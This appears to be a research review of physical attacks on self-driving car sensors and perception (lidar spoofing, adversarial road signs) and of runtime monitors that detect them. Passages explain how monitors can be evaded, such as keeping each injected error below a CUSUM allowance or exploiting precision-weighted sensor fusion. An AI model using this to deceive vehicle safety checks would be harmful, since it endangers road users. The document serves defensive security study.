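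Sato and colleagues have hidden a person from a lidar at 60 km/h and caused a collision at 5 km/h. They think it very likely that a fast self-driving car would also hit an object it could not detect. This seems right for a car that relies on lidar alone, since speed does not help the software find a missing object. It is much less certain for a robotaxi, whose cameras and radar might still detect the person.

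Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial vehicles may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies working on automated driving. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate. The request suggests that the manufacturer took the problem seriously, but doesn't show that the attack would have worked on its cars.

### Altered road signs and commercial cars

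Outsiders cannot inspect the inner workings of commercial systems, but researchers can buy or rent a car and test how it behaves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs could consistently fool one commercial system in real driving conditions. This result does not show whether other cars have the same weakness.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers reproduced three published methods that put printed patterns on a sign so that recognition software fails to detect it. Because they could not see inside the commercial systems, they developed the patterns on publicly available software and hoped they would also work on the cars. They ran the tests in sunshine on the roof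 of a car park, at 5 mph (8 km/h).

Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, including one car that could recognise both. Combining these functions with the attack methods and the software used to develop the patterns gave 30 tests, each repeated three times. The attack failed every time in 28 tests and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition.

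The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar software. Yet one of the two successful attacks used a method that had worked less than 20% of the time on unfamiliar research software, so a commercial product can be easier to fool than the research models.

Part of the explanation may be that some cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Because a brief detection is enough for such a car to store a sign, an attack that hides a real sign must succeed throughout the approach, while an attack that creates a false one only has to succeed once.

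The difference can be large. Suppose the approach to a sign has *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to recognise and remember the sign, and an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *x*. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are:

- hiding a real sign: *xᵐ*
- creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, an attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign and a 97% chance of creating a false one. Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of this calculation to three hiding methods, using outdoor tests on research software that the attacker knew completely. The success rates fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%.

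Assuming independence probably exaggerates the effect. A pattern that fools the software at 20 metres is likely to fool it at 19 metres too, which makes hiding a sign easier than the formula implies. Memory also cannot explain all the commercial results, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack and the car that was fooled did remember them.

The commercial tests covered only attempts to hide signs, so the low success rate does not measure how well false signs work. If the calculation is even roughly right, false signs are the greater danger to cars with this kind of memory. Wang and colleagues also judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, so they tested the car's perception, not its movement.

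They estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them. Results can vary a lot even within one vehicle, as with the car that was fooled on stop signs but not on speed-limit signs.

### Interference with cars in service

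A limited search of news reports up to late 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using a laser, other light or radio signals against the sensors of a road vehicle in service. The search did not cover interference with satellite positioning.

People have interfered with robotaxis in simpler ways. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* reports that in 2024, a man in San Francisco tried to cover the sensors of a stopped self-driving car with passengers inside, which effectively disabled it. This was physical tampering that required him to reach the car.

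Other attackers have relied on the car detecting them correctly. Griffith describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo robotaxi and tried to lift it while threatening its three passengers. The car would not drive away with a person so close, and Waymo's support staff would not direct it to. The attack lasted about six minutes, until the man moved far enough away for the car to leave.

Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police believe one man has thrown eggs at the company's cars around 30 times. The man has also reportedly obstructed them with his own car and with traffic cones, which are real objects that even perfectly working sensors would detect.

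The lack of known laser or radio attacks is weak evidence that there have been none. A car that brakes for an object that isn't there and then drives on may leave only a record of unexplained braking. According to Stumpf, Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, which provides a lot of evidence about random faults but much less about attacks.

### Is the threat exaggerated or under-tested?

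Several findings support the view that the threat is exaggerated. Most of the sign attacks failed on commercial cars, and the lidar collision involved a slow research vehicle with an older sensor. Printed commands, such as those in *CHAI*, have been tested only in simulation and on a miniature car, and Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, doubts that they endanger existing autonomous vehicles yet. A vandal who only wants to stop a robotaxi can stand in front of it. Aiming a laser at the lidar on a moving car takes far more effort and, on current evidence, would achieve little more for the vandal.

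The same evidence can also be used to argue that the threat is under-tested. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that most used recorded data or simulation, and few examined systems that combine sensors. The paper acknowledges that cost, safety rules and access to equipment limit physical tests. Those limits would keep the evidence scarce even if the attacks worked well.

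Some apparent barriers were also just limits of the researchers' equipment. Laser attacks on moving lidars worked at 5 km/h, and then at 60 km/h after a team built a better aiming system. Attacks have caused dangerous movement in a production car as well as in research vehicles. In 2016, ultrasound jamming made a Tesla hit obstacles while parking itself.

Both readings are partly right. There is good evidence that a published attack will probably fail on a car chosen at random, but the evidence is poor on what would happen if a capable attacker picked one model and prepared for it. Such an attacker would need only one pattern or signal that works, and could look for one by buying the same car and testing many in private. In the sign tests, two of the six patterns tried on one car's stop-sign function worked every time.

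## Why is checking before release not enough?

A manufacturer could respond to such an attacker by testing more attacks, proving more properties and training more robust software before the car goes on sale. The argument for continuing to check after that has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can list every input that a car will meet in use.
2. An attacker can choose an input that the tests did not include.
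3. People go on inventing attacks after a car's release.
4. The car's software and surroundings change.
5. Therefore some checking has to continue while the car operates.

### Inputs that nobody can list

A colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, can take about 10¹⁹⁵³⁶ forms. Most of these are noise or near-copies of each other, so testers only have to cover the different kinds of situation. But the number of kinds also multiplies as conditions combine.

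In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. A car that first recognises a stop sign from 40 metres away can therefore stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one. Testers have to test combinations of road surface, speed, light, weather and anything that might hide the sign. In the team's mostly simulated experiments, fog and low sun harmed recognition most, and performance dropped further when bad weather coincided with an obstruction.

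Testers also have no definition that tells them when they have finished. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connected Dependability Cage* that engineers can state the goal of detecting pedestrians but cannot specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels across every posture and visual condition.

The first premise is therefore sound, but it does not rule out relying on tests. The miles driven in testing are a sample, and a sample can support conclusions about inputs it does not include.

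### What 100 million clean miles show

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of failing in each mile, independently of the others. The chance of driving *N* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e⁻ᵖᴺ = 0.05, so *p* = ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

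If self-driving cars travel 100 million miles without a failure, we can bound their failure rate at 3 per 100 million miles. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't establish that from those miles alone.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, examined whether test driving could show that self-driving cars are safe. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles for comparison. By the formula above, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Some of the comparisons they considered required hundreds of billions of miles, and they thought the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required miles.

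That time estimate is now out of date. If a kind of failure had never occurred in Waymo's 270 million driverless miles, those miles would bound its rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles. But Waymo covered many of them in service and presumably changed its software during that time, so they are not a test of one finished product before release.

The more serious limit is the conditions in which the miles are driven. In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, a colleague of Martyn Thomas's calculated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show that their crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions".

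An attacker can break that condition. Let *q* be the share of miles in which someone attacks the car, and *s* the chance that an attack causes a failure. The overall failure rate per mile is then

(1 − *q*)*p* + *qs*.

If nobody attacked the car during testing, the clean miles put a bound on *p*, the rate of failure without an attack, but provide no information about *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose that attacks later occur in one mile per million and half of them succeed. They would add 50 failures per 100 million miles, about 17 times the bound from 100 million clean miles. These figures are invented, but the attacker controls both how often attacks occur and how often they succeed. Adding attacks to the test drives would measure *s* only for the attacks that the testers chose.

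No laser or radio attack on a car in service has been confirmed, so *q* may be close to zero at present. If so, mileage may be a fair guide to today's risk, but it is a poor guide to next year's because the attack rate can rise without any change in the car, and a method that works on one car is likely to work on every car with the same sensors and software.

### New attacks, new software and new roads

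The second premise holds only if harmful inputs exist outside the tested set and an attacker can find them and produce them on a road. The road tests described earlier support this for some vehicles, although most of the altered signs did not work on commercial cars. Manufacturers can add every published attack to their tests, which makes untested harmful inputs harder to find.

The evidence for the third premise is the history of the research. The designer of a lidar that went on sale in 2022 could have varied the timing of its pulses to prevent interference, but could not have tested it before release against the flooding attack of 2023. In 2026, researchers published the attacks on high-dynamic-range cameras and the simple striped patterns that mislead stereo cameras. A decade of new attacks is a good reason to plan for more, although it does not prove that more will follow.

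The fourth premise is true, but only half of it supports the conclusion. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards systems that engineers train as a whole instead of module by module. When such a system replaces older software, test results for the old software are weak evidence of how the new system will behave. However, a manufacturer could test each new version before installing it. The rules on software updates are a separate matter.

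Changes in the surroundings are harder to deal with because the manufacturer doesn't control them. Vassilev and colleagues give the examples of a temporary stop sign near roadworks and a stored map that is out of date. Only a system running at the time can detect such changes.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

A test checks one input, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a set, including those an attacker has yet to try. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem in general terms. For a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a property *ψ*, the aim is to prove that

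*ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*.

Researchers usually choose *X* to be a small region around one known image. For a photograph of a stop sign, *X* might contain every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than *ε*. The property is then that the network classifies every image in *X* as a stop sign.

Verification programs calculate a range that must contain all the network's possible outputs for that region. If every output in that range is correct, they have proved the property. But the calculated range is usually too wide. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes their sum and another their difference. Adding the two results gives twice the first input, so the true range is −2 to 2. A method that treats the neurons as independent gives −4 to 4, and such errors grow from layer to layer.

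More precise methods keep track of these connections and split the problem into cases when the range is still too wide. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the network. The calculations must also fit in a graphics processor's memory.

The annual competition for such programs is a good guide to what they can handle. The table shows the results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

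| Network | Size | Problems | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Network size isn't the only obstacle. The program proved every property of the largest network, though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. For the much smaller traffic-sign networks, where no pixel value could change by more than 15, it proved none of the properties, and in 36 cases it found a slightly altered image that broke the property. Finding such images before release is useful, but they show that the property does not hold.

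Transformers, a network design that many newer driving systems use, remain difficult to verify even when they are very small. In one competition, a program reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false claim, and the same program gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Outside the competition, *Veriphi* (2026) reports verifying a logistics model with 106 million parameters, with proofs for four of the ten problems sampled.

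Larger proofs would still leave a gap, because an attacker is not limited to *X*. The transformer problems allowed each pixel value to change by one step out of 255. The pulsed light described earlier made some camera frames at least 80% darker, which would take a pixel from 200 to 40 or below. A printed patch changes fewer pixels but can change them completely.

Researchers can choose sets that are closer to physical events. One benchmark in the competition covers camera movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another benchmark, a generative network draws a car at a given distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and disproved 12. These proofs cover only scenes that the generative network can draw, and an attacker's light may produce others.

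A proof about the network cannot help when the network interprets its input correctly but the input is false, as when interference adds a nonexistent wall to a car's sensor data and the network reports it.

### Training against attacks and certifying the result

In adversarial training, engineers generate attacks on a network while training it and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) say in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that adversarial training and certified defences are resource-intensive and limited to specific kinds of attack, which makes them less practical for real-time driving, but they give no measurements for vehicles to support this. Adversarial training by itself also offers no guarantee. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that a model that passes today's evaluations may still fail against more sophisticated attacks.

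Certified robustness adds a proof that the answer stays the same for every input change up to a stated size. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs. The second column gives the largest change allowed in each pixel value.

| Images | Allowed change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust |
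|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10, protection against the larger change lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. These networks were not built for driving, but a car's resistance to faint alterations would not make up for misreading that many more signs in normal driving.

Hu and colleagues use another method that scales much better. They limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. If the output *f*(*x*) changes by at most *K* times the change in the input, and its sign decides between two answers, then no input change smaller than |*f*(*x*)|/*K* can alter the answer. This value is the guaranteed radius, which is 0.6 for an output of 0.6 and *K* = 1. But the limits of successive layers multiply, so ten layers with a limit of 2 each give *K* = 1,024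 and a radius of about 0.0006. Hu and colleagues keep the limit at 1 throughout *LipNeXt*, and have trained models with one to two billion parameters.

Size is therefore no longer a barrier for networks designed to be certifiable, but the radius, which is the largest change a certificate covers, still is. The largest gain that Hu and colleagues report on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, is up to 8% at a radius of 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour of one pixel from 0 to 1 already reaches that radius, and a sticker on a sign can alter thousands of pixels.

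Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. It works with almost any classifier, but its guarantee is probabilistic. It typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). At ten frames a second, 100,000 copies per frame would mean a million runs of the network a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times. It also shows that the share of inputs with a guarantee falls quickly as the distance covered grows, with one earlier method certifying 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3.

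These certificates also apply only to particular images. A manufacturer can certify its test images before release, but guaranteeing the result for a frame captured on the road requires a calculation on that frame, so certified robustness used this way is a runtime check.

### Could better sensors and models replace runtime checks?

An engineer might reasonably prefer removing a weakness to watching for its effects. Varying the pulse timing defeated the ghost-wall method on newer lidars, and a good filter protected one camera from infrared light. Neither measure makes a car brake for a false alarm, as a monitor might. A stronger objection is that a monitor's designer knows no more about future attacks than a sensor's designer. If that lack of knowledge leaves the sensor vulnerable, it should leave the monitor vulnerable too.

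The history of lidar is the best reply to the first point. Researchers got around variable timing by flooding the receiver, and later got around pulse fingerprinting too. Each improvement blocked the attacks its designers had in mind, but not later ones. Certified robustness is a partial exception because it covers every attack within its radius, including those nobody has invented yet. However, an attacker can make a change larger than that radius.

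A monitor that compares lidar and camera data can detect a deception without knowing how it was carried out, but it will miss one that deceives both sensors consistently. Tsai and colleagues think that checks for abnormal behaviour are better than other methods at finding unfamiliar attacks, but warn that an inaccurate model of normal driving can cause many false alarms or missed attacks.

The argument therefore supports continued checking alongside better sensors and models. It does not show that any existing monitor detects enough attacks, that it detects them soon enough to matter, or that the checking must happen inside the car. Engineers reviewing driving records every night would count as continued checking, but their review would come too late to stop a car from braking for a wall that isn't there.

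## How can a car detect that its sensors are being deceived?

A monitor can catch a false reading only by comparing it with something the attacker has not changed. Researchers have tried four kinds of comparison. A sensor that emits its own signal can check whether an echo matches what it sent. A monitor can compare each reading with the one predicted by a model of the car's motion. It can also check whether the scene follows normal patterns, such as people moving differently from cars and solid objects blocking the view behind them. Finally, a neural network can learn from examples to distinguish clean data from attacked data.

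Each comparison depends on an assumption about what the attacker cannot do. That assumption matters at least as much as a published detection rate, because researchers usually measure the rate in conditions where the assumption holds.

### Echoes that should not be there

Active sensors, such as lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors, emit a signal and measure what comes back. In 2015, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues introduced PyCRA, a scheme for detecting attacks on them. Their 2016 paper, *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, extends PyCRA to cover recovery from an attack.

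PyCRA adapts a method from computer security called challenge and response. One computer sends another a random number, and only the genuine partner can work out the right reply. A wall can't work anything out, but it reflects whatever reaches it and nothing else. The sensor can therefore test an echo as follows:

1. It emits its normal signal most of the time.
2. At random moments, it changes the signal or stays silent.
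3. It keeps listening and measures what arrives.
4. If a response arrives during a silence, or does not match the changed signal, the monitor reports an attack.

Suppose a lidar skips one scheduled pulse in 20 at random, and an attacker sends a false echo for every scheduled pulse. An echo that arrives after a skipped pulse reveals the attack. The chance that the lidar skips none of *k* scheduled pulses is 0.95ᵏ, which is under 5% after 60 pulses. A lidar fires thousands of pulses a second, so a suspicious echo would appear almost at once. The monitor should wait for several before reporting an attack, because a single one may come from another car's lidar.

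An attacker can evade random silences by sending a false echo only after each pulse arrives. But that echo cannot reach the sensor before light has travelled to the attacker and back, so the phantom object can't appear closer than the attacker. To place it nearer, the attacker has to anticipate the next pulse, and so risks sending an echo during a silence, which reveals the attack. For sensors with a continuous signal, PyCRA relies on the attacker's reaction time instead. When the sensor stops transmitting, the attacker's signal continues for a moment, and a sensor that measures quickly enough will detect it. An attacker with faster electronics may be able to stop in time.

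The test also has limits that making it faster would not remove. The mirrors that Yahia and colleagues put beside a road reflect the lidar's own pulses, so they return nothing when the lidar is silent, and the test does not detect them. The test cannot be used on cameras and satellite receivers, because they emit no signal to vary. Each silence also means a lost measurement. Skipping one pulse in 20 thins out a lidar image by 5%, which is tolerable, but a controller that needs a continuous reading could lose control of the vehicle if the silences were long or frequent.

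Newer lidars make their signals unpredictable without going silent. A lidar that varies its pulse timing still records when each pulse left, so it measures the distance to real objects correctly. An attacker has to guess when to send a false pulse, and the guess is off by however much the timing changed. Since d = cΔt/2, an unexpected shift of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 metres. An attacker trying to fake a wall therefore produces points scattered at different distances.

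Pulse fingerprinting also makes an attack harder by letting a lidar discard returns that lack the right pattern. Later work has weakened this defense, as Sato and colleagues showed in road tests by hiding a pedestrian from the lidar.

Both features were originally meant to prevent interference between cars, and for that a lidar only has to discard the unwanted pulses. A monitor would also need the lidar to report how many it discarded. A count far above what other cars' lidars could explain would be good evidence of flooding, even if it did not reveal what the flood was hiding.

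### Readings that do not fit the car's motion

To detect a false satellite position, or a gyroscope that someone has disturbed with sound, a monitor can check the readings against the mechanics of the car, because speed and steering angle largely determine how fast a car turns. Varying the probe cannot expose either kind of interference.

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, built a monitor of this kind for drones and ground vehicles. They first used recordings of normal operation to fit the constants in a model of each vehicle's motion. For the ground vehicle, the model gives the rate of turn as

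(*v* / *l*ᵣ) sin *β*, where tan *β* = *l*ᵣ tan *δ* / (*l*ᵣ + *l*_f).

Here *v* is the speed, *δ* is the steering angle of the front wheels, and *l*_f and *l*ᵣ are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear axles. *β* is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. For a car with both axles 1.4 metres from the centre of mass, travelling at 10 metres per second with its front wheels turned by 2 degrees, the model predicts a turn of about 7 degrees per second. If the gyroscope reads 12 degrees per second, the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction, is about 5 degrees per second.

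SAVIOR makes its predictions with an extended Kalman filter. The filter repeatedly predicts the vehicle's state from the previous state and the latest commands, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new sensor readings. The less certain the prediction is compared with the readings, the further it moves.

Sensors are noisy, so a single residual means little. If the alarm went off at every small residual, it would go off constantly, and if it ignored them all, it would miss an attack that adds a small error to every reading. SAVIOR therefore keeps a running total, *S*, for each sensor:

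*S*(*k* + 1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

At each step *k*, the monitor adds the size of the residual *r*(*k*) to a running total *S* and subtracts a fixed allowance *b* for ordinary noise. The total never goes below zero, so a long period of good readings cannot offset large residuals during a later attack. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold. Engineers call this a cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM.

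As an illustration, let *b* be 0.3 and the threshold 2, and start *S* at zero.

| Step | *S* if every residual is 0.2 | *S* if every residual is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 (alarm) |

The total equals the threshold at the fourth step and exceeds it at the fifth, which raises the alarm. One isolated residual of 1.5 would raise *S* to 1.2, and ordinary residuals of 0.2 would then bring it back to zero over the next 12 steps, with no alarm. A steady residual of 0.4 would take 21 steps to raise the alarm, and one of 0.3 would never raise it, so an attacker could avoid detection by keeping each false change small.

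Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on an Intel drone and on a small car they built on a Traxxas model-car chassis. They compared it with an earlier monitor that used a simpler, linear model of motion and added up errors within fixed time windows. They report that SAVIOR caught more attacks, caught them sooner and raised fewer false alarms. The two monitors differed in both the model and the way they added up errors, so the overall result doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

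They also designed attacks to do as much damage as possible without triggering either monitor. These attacks still pushed the drone off course, but less far under SAVIOR. SAVIOR used about 5% of the drone's processing capacity and 2% of the car's, so a road car probably has enough computing power to run it. However, the model leaves out some conditions that a road car meets. On ice, for example, the front wheels can turn while the car goes straight, and the residual will grow even though every sensor is working properly.

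The larger limitation is that the model describes only the car itself. A ghost wall 12 metres ahead is consistent with any speed and steering angle, so SAVIOR would not flag it. If the car braked for the wall, the braking would look normal too.

### Objects that do not behave like their labels

Checking other objects is harder because the car doesn't control them and can't predict their movements exactly. But it can test whether an object's movement fits the label the perception software gave it. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) uses this test to detect misclassification attacks, in which a printed or projected pattern makes the software mislabel an object.

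PercepGuard, a system by Man and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate each tracked object's class from how its boxes move and change over time. If the perception software has labelled the object a person but the network classifies it as a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The system also takes into account the speed of the car carrying the camera, because otherwise a person standing still could seem to rush towards the camera whenever the car drove forwards.

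Man and colleagues report that PercepGuard detected 99% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 5%, when the attackers knew how it worked. In real-world experiments with patterns shown on screens or by projectors, it detected 96% of attacks on average. PercepGuard judges an object by its track, so the percentages presumably count tracked objects, not frames or hours of driving. If so, five ordinary objects in 100 caused a false alarm, and a car that tracked 60 objects a minute in a busy street (an invented figure) would have three false alarms a minute.

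An independent test produced a similar detection rate but many more false alarms. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, ran PercepGuard on their own set of attacks, where it detected 95.9% of them with a false positive rate of 23.3%. It identified vehicles well but often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. One reason was that the attacks did not work in every frame, so objects seemed to vanish and reappear farther along, which PercepGuard mistook for high speed. Yu's team was presenting a rival system and used different data, but the rise from 5% to 23% suggests that a false alarm rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

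PhySense, the rival system, uses more evidence than movement. It estimates each object's position in three dimensions from the camera image, then considers four things:

- size
- surface texture, such as the difference between metal and cloth
- behaviour over time, such as how the object turns and accelerates
- interaction with other objects, since a driver will keep a distance from the car in front whatever label the software has given it

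PhySense represents the scene as a network of objects, with a link between any two that seem to be interacting, and searches for the set of object labels that best fits all the evidence. If an object's label differs from the one the perception software gave it, PhySense raises an alarm, and its own label can serve as a correction.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on tens of thousands of short clips, each tracking one object, from two collections of recorded driving and a simulator. PhySense detected more than 99% of the attacks that had fooled the perception software and gave the right label for about 98%. Its false positive rate ranged from 0% to 5%, depending on the dataset. Many of its errors came from confusing cars with trucks, which the researchers think would rarely change what a self-driving car does. It took an average of 0.037 seconds per input.

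PhySense's accuracy depended on several clues. The share of attacked objects it labelled correctly fell from 98% to 70% without size, and to between 83% and 89% when texture, behaviour or interaction was removed instead. To keep an object mislabelled, an attacker therefore has to disguise several properties at once and keep the disguise consistent over time. When the researchers designed patterns specifically to defeat PhySense, 12% of those made with the most effective method got past it at least once.

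The team also collected 8.6 hours of real driving with a Tesla Model 3, using printed patterns, screens and a projector for the attacks. They copied the video from the car and analysed it with their own perception software, so they did not test Tesla's. No monitor ran in the car during the drives. Screen and projector attacks often failed in daylight, so the team tested them in garages and on roads in the evening. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets because passing traffic sometimes hid the target.

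### Using the camera to test what other sensors report

PercepGuard and PhySense look for mislabelled objects, but many sensor attacks create objects, hide them or shift the car's estimated position. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tries to cover all of these with one check, based on how fixed points move through a camera image as the car drives.

PhyScout picks out corners and edges in each image, which it calls keypoints, and matches them between frames. It works out where they are in three dimensions from how they shift. It can then predict where each keypoint should appear in the next image and measure how far off the prediction is. A small error means that the camera images are consistent with each other. The monitor combines this error with what the rest of the system reports:

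- If the reported position suddenly jumps but the keypoints move smoothly, the position is false.
- If the reported position drifts, predictions based on it miss the real keypoints. In a simulated test that added 20 centimetres to the position in every frame, the error reached 132, against an alarm threshold of 40.
- If the system reports an obstacle, PhyScout assigns its reported distance to the keypoints inside its box. If those keypoints really belong to a distant kerb, the predictions fail.
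- If an obstacle disappears from the system's list while its keypoints carry on as before, it is probably still there.
- If an object's label changes while its keypoints do not, the new label is suspect.

An ordinary mistake by the perception software would cause the last two conflicts as well, so neither is proof of an attack.

PhyScout's main attraction is its speed. In the simulator, it finished its check in 55 to 75 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while false data took 208 milliseconds to pass through Apollo's software and affect the controls. An alarm could therefore arrive before the car acted on the false data. The agreement rule in the invented ghost-wall trace was too slow to give such a warning.

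There is little evidence that PhyScout works on real attacks. Xu and colleagues simulated attacks by writing false positions, obstacles and labels directly into Apollo's internal messages. They argue that this makes the attacks steadier, and so harder to detect, than real ones. But the simulation leaves the camera image unchanged, and they acknowledge that a physical attack on the camera could also disturb the keypoints. Their only real-world test used a small indoor robot moving at 1 metre per second towards printed stop signs. In a small number of trials, PhyScout detected every altered sign and raised no false alarms at the genuine ones.

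The method also depends on one camera, and it does not cover heavy fog or very dim light. In tests by Domeke and colleagues, pulsed light made half of a camera's frames much darker, which would remove the keypoints that the monitor needs.

### Missing shadows

Lidar data contains another regularity that needs no camera. A solid object blocks the laser, so the lidar should record nothing directly behind it. If the lidar is *H* metres above the road and an object of height *h* is *d* metres away, the shadow on the road extends to a distance of

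*dH* / (*H* − *h*).

A car 1.5 metres tall and 10 metres from a lidar mounted 2 metres above the road casts a shadow that ends 40 metres from the lidar. If the lidar still receives reflections from the road 20 metres away in that direction, the car is probably not real.

Sun and colleagues showed that detectors ignore this clue and proposed countermeasures based on it. The attacker creates the 60-point phantom described earlier by changing the distance recorded by about 60 of the 2,000 beams that a real car would reflect. The other 1,940 pass through the space where the car appears to be and reflect off whatever lies beyond, so a monitor would detect that 97% of the beams had passed through a supposedly solid object.

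Lidar shadows can also reveal a hidden object. If an attacker removes a car from the lidar data, the road behind it will still be missing, so a self-driving car has reason to slow down when it detects a shadow with no object in front of it. Wet or very dark surfaces can leave similar gaps because they return too little light to measure. Fences and hedges can make a real object seem to lack a shadow, because some of the beams pass through them.

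A shadow check relies on the assumption that the attacker can add only a few points. That was reasonable for the laser attacks of 2019 and 2020, but the radio interference in *PhantomLiDAR* added many times more. If an attacker could arrange that many points at will, they could fill in the whole outline of a car and leave no beams passing through it.

### Why sensor fusion helps, and how one sensor can dominate it

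A lidar phantom that passes the shadow check may still be missing from the camera image and the radar data. To fool a car that combines all three sensors, an attacker has to make the same object appear in several of them, at the same place and time and with the same movement. This is much harder than deceiving one sensor and is the strongest argument for sensor fusion as a defence.

The benefit depends on how the car combines its sensors. A common method is to average their measurements and give more weight to the more precise ones. If two sensors report distances *x*₁ and *x*₂ with typical errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the combined estimate is

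*x* = (*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²).

Suppose the camera estimates that the nearest car is 30 metres away, with a typical error of 3 metres. An attacker makes the lidar report 12 metres, and the lidar's typical error is only 0.1 metres. When the two readings are weighted by precision, the combined estimate is 12.02 metres, so the camera has almost no influence. This weighting is sensible when neither sensor has been tampered with, but it lets an attacker who controls the lidar's reading control almost all of the combined estimate.

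The two original measurements differ by 18 metres, six times the camera's typical error. A monitor that compared them before the software averaged them would detect this discrepancy, but the average alone doesn't show it. Fusing the sensors' measurements therefore doesn't cross-check them.

A disagreement between sensors does not show which one is right. If a car with two sensors brakes when either one reports an obstacle, an attacker can cause needless braking by making one sensor report a false obstacle. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, an attacker can prevent braking by hiding a real obstacle from one sensor.

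| Rule | Sensors to deceive to create a phantom | Sensors to deceive to hide a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an object | One | Both |
| Brake only if both sensors report it | Both | One |

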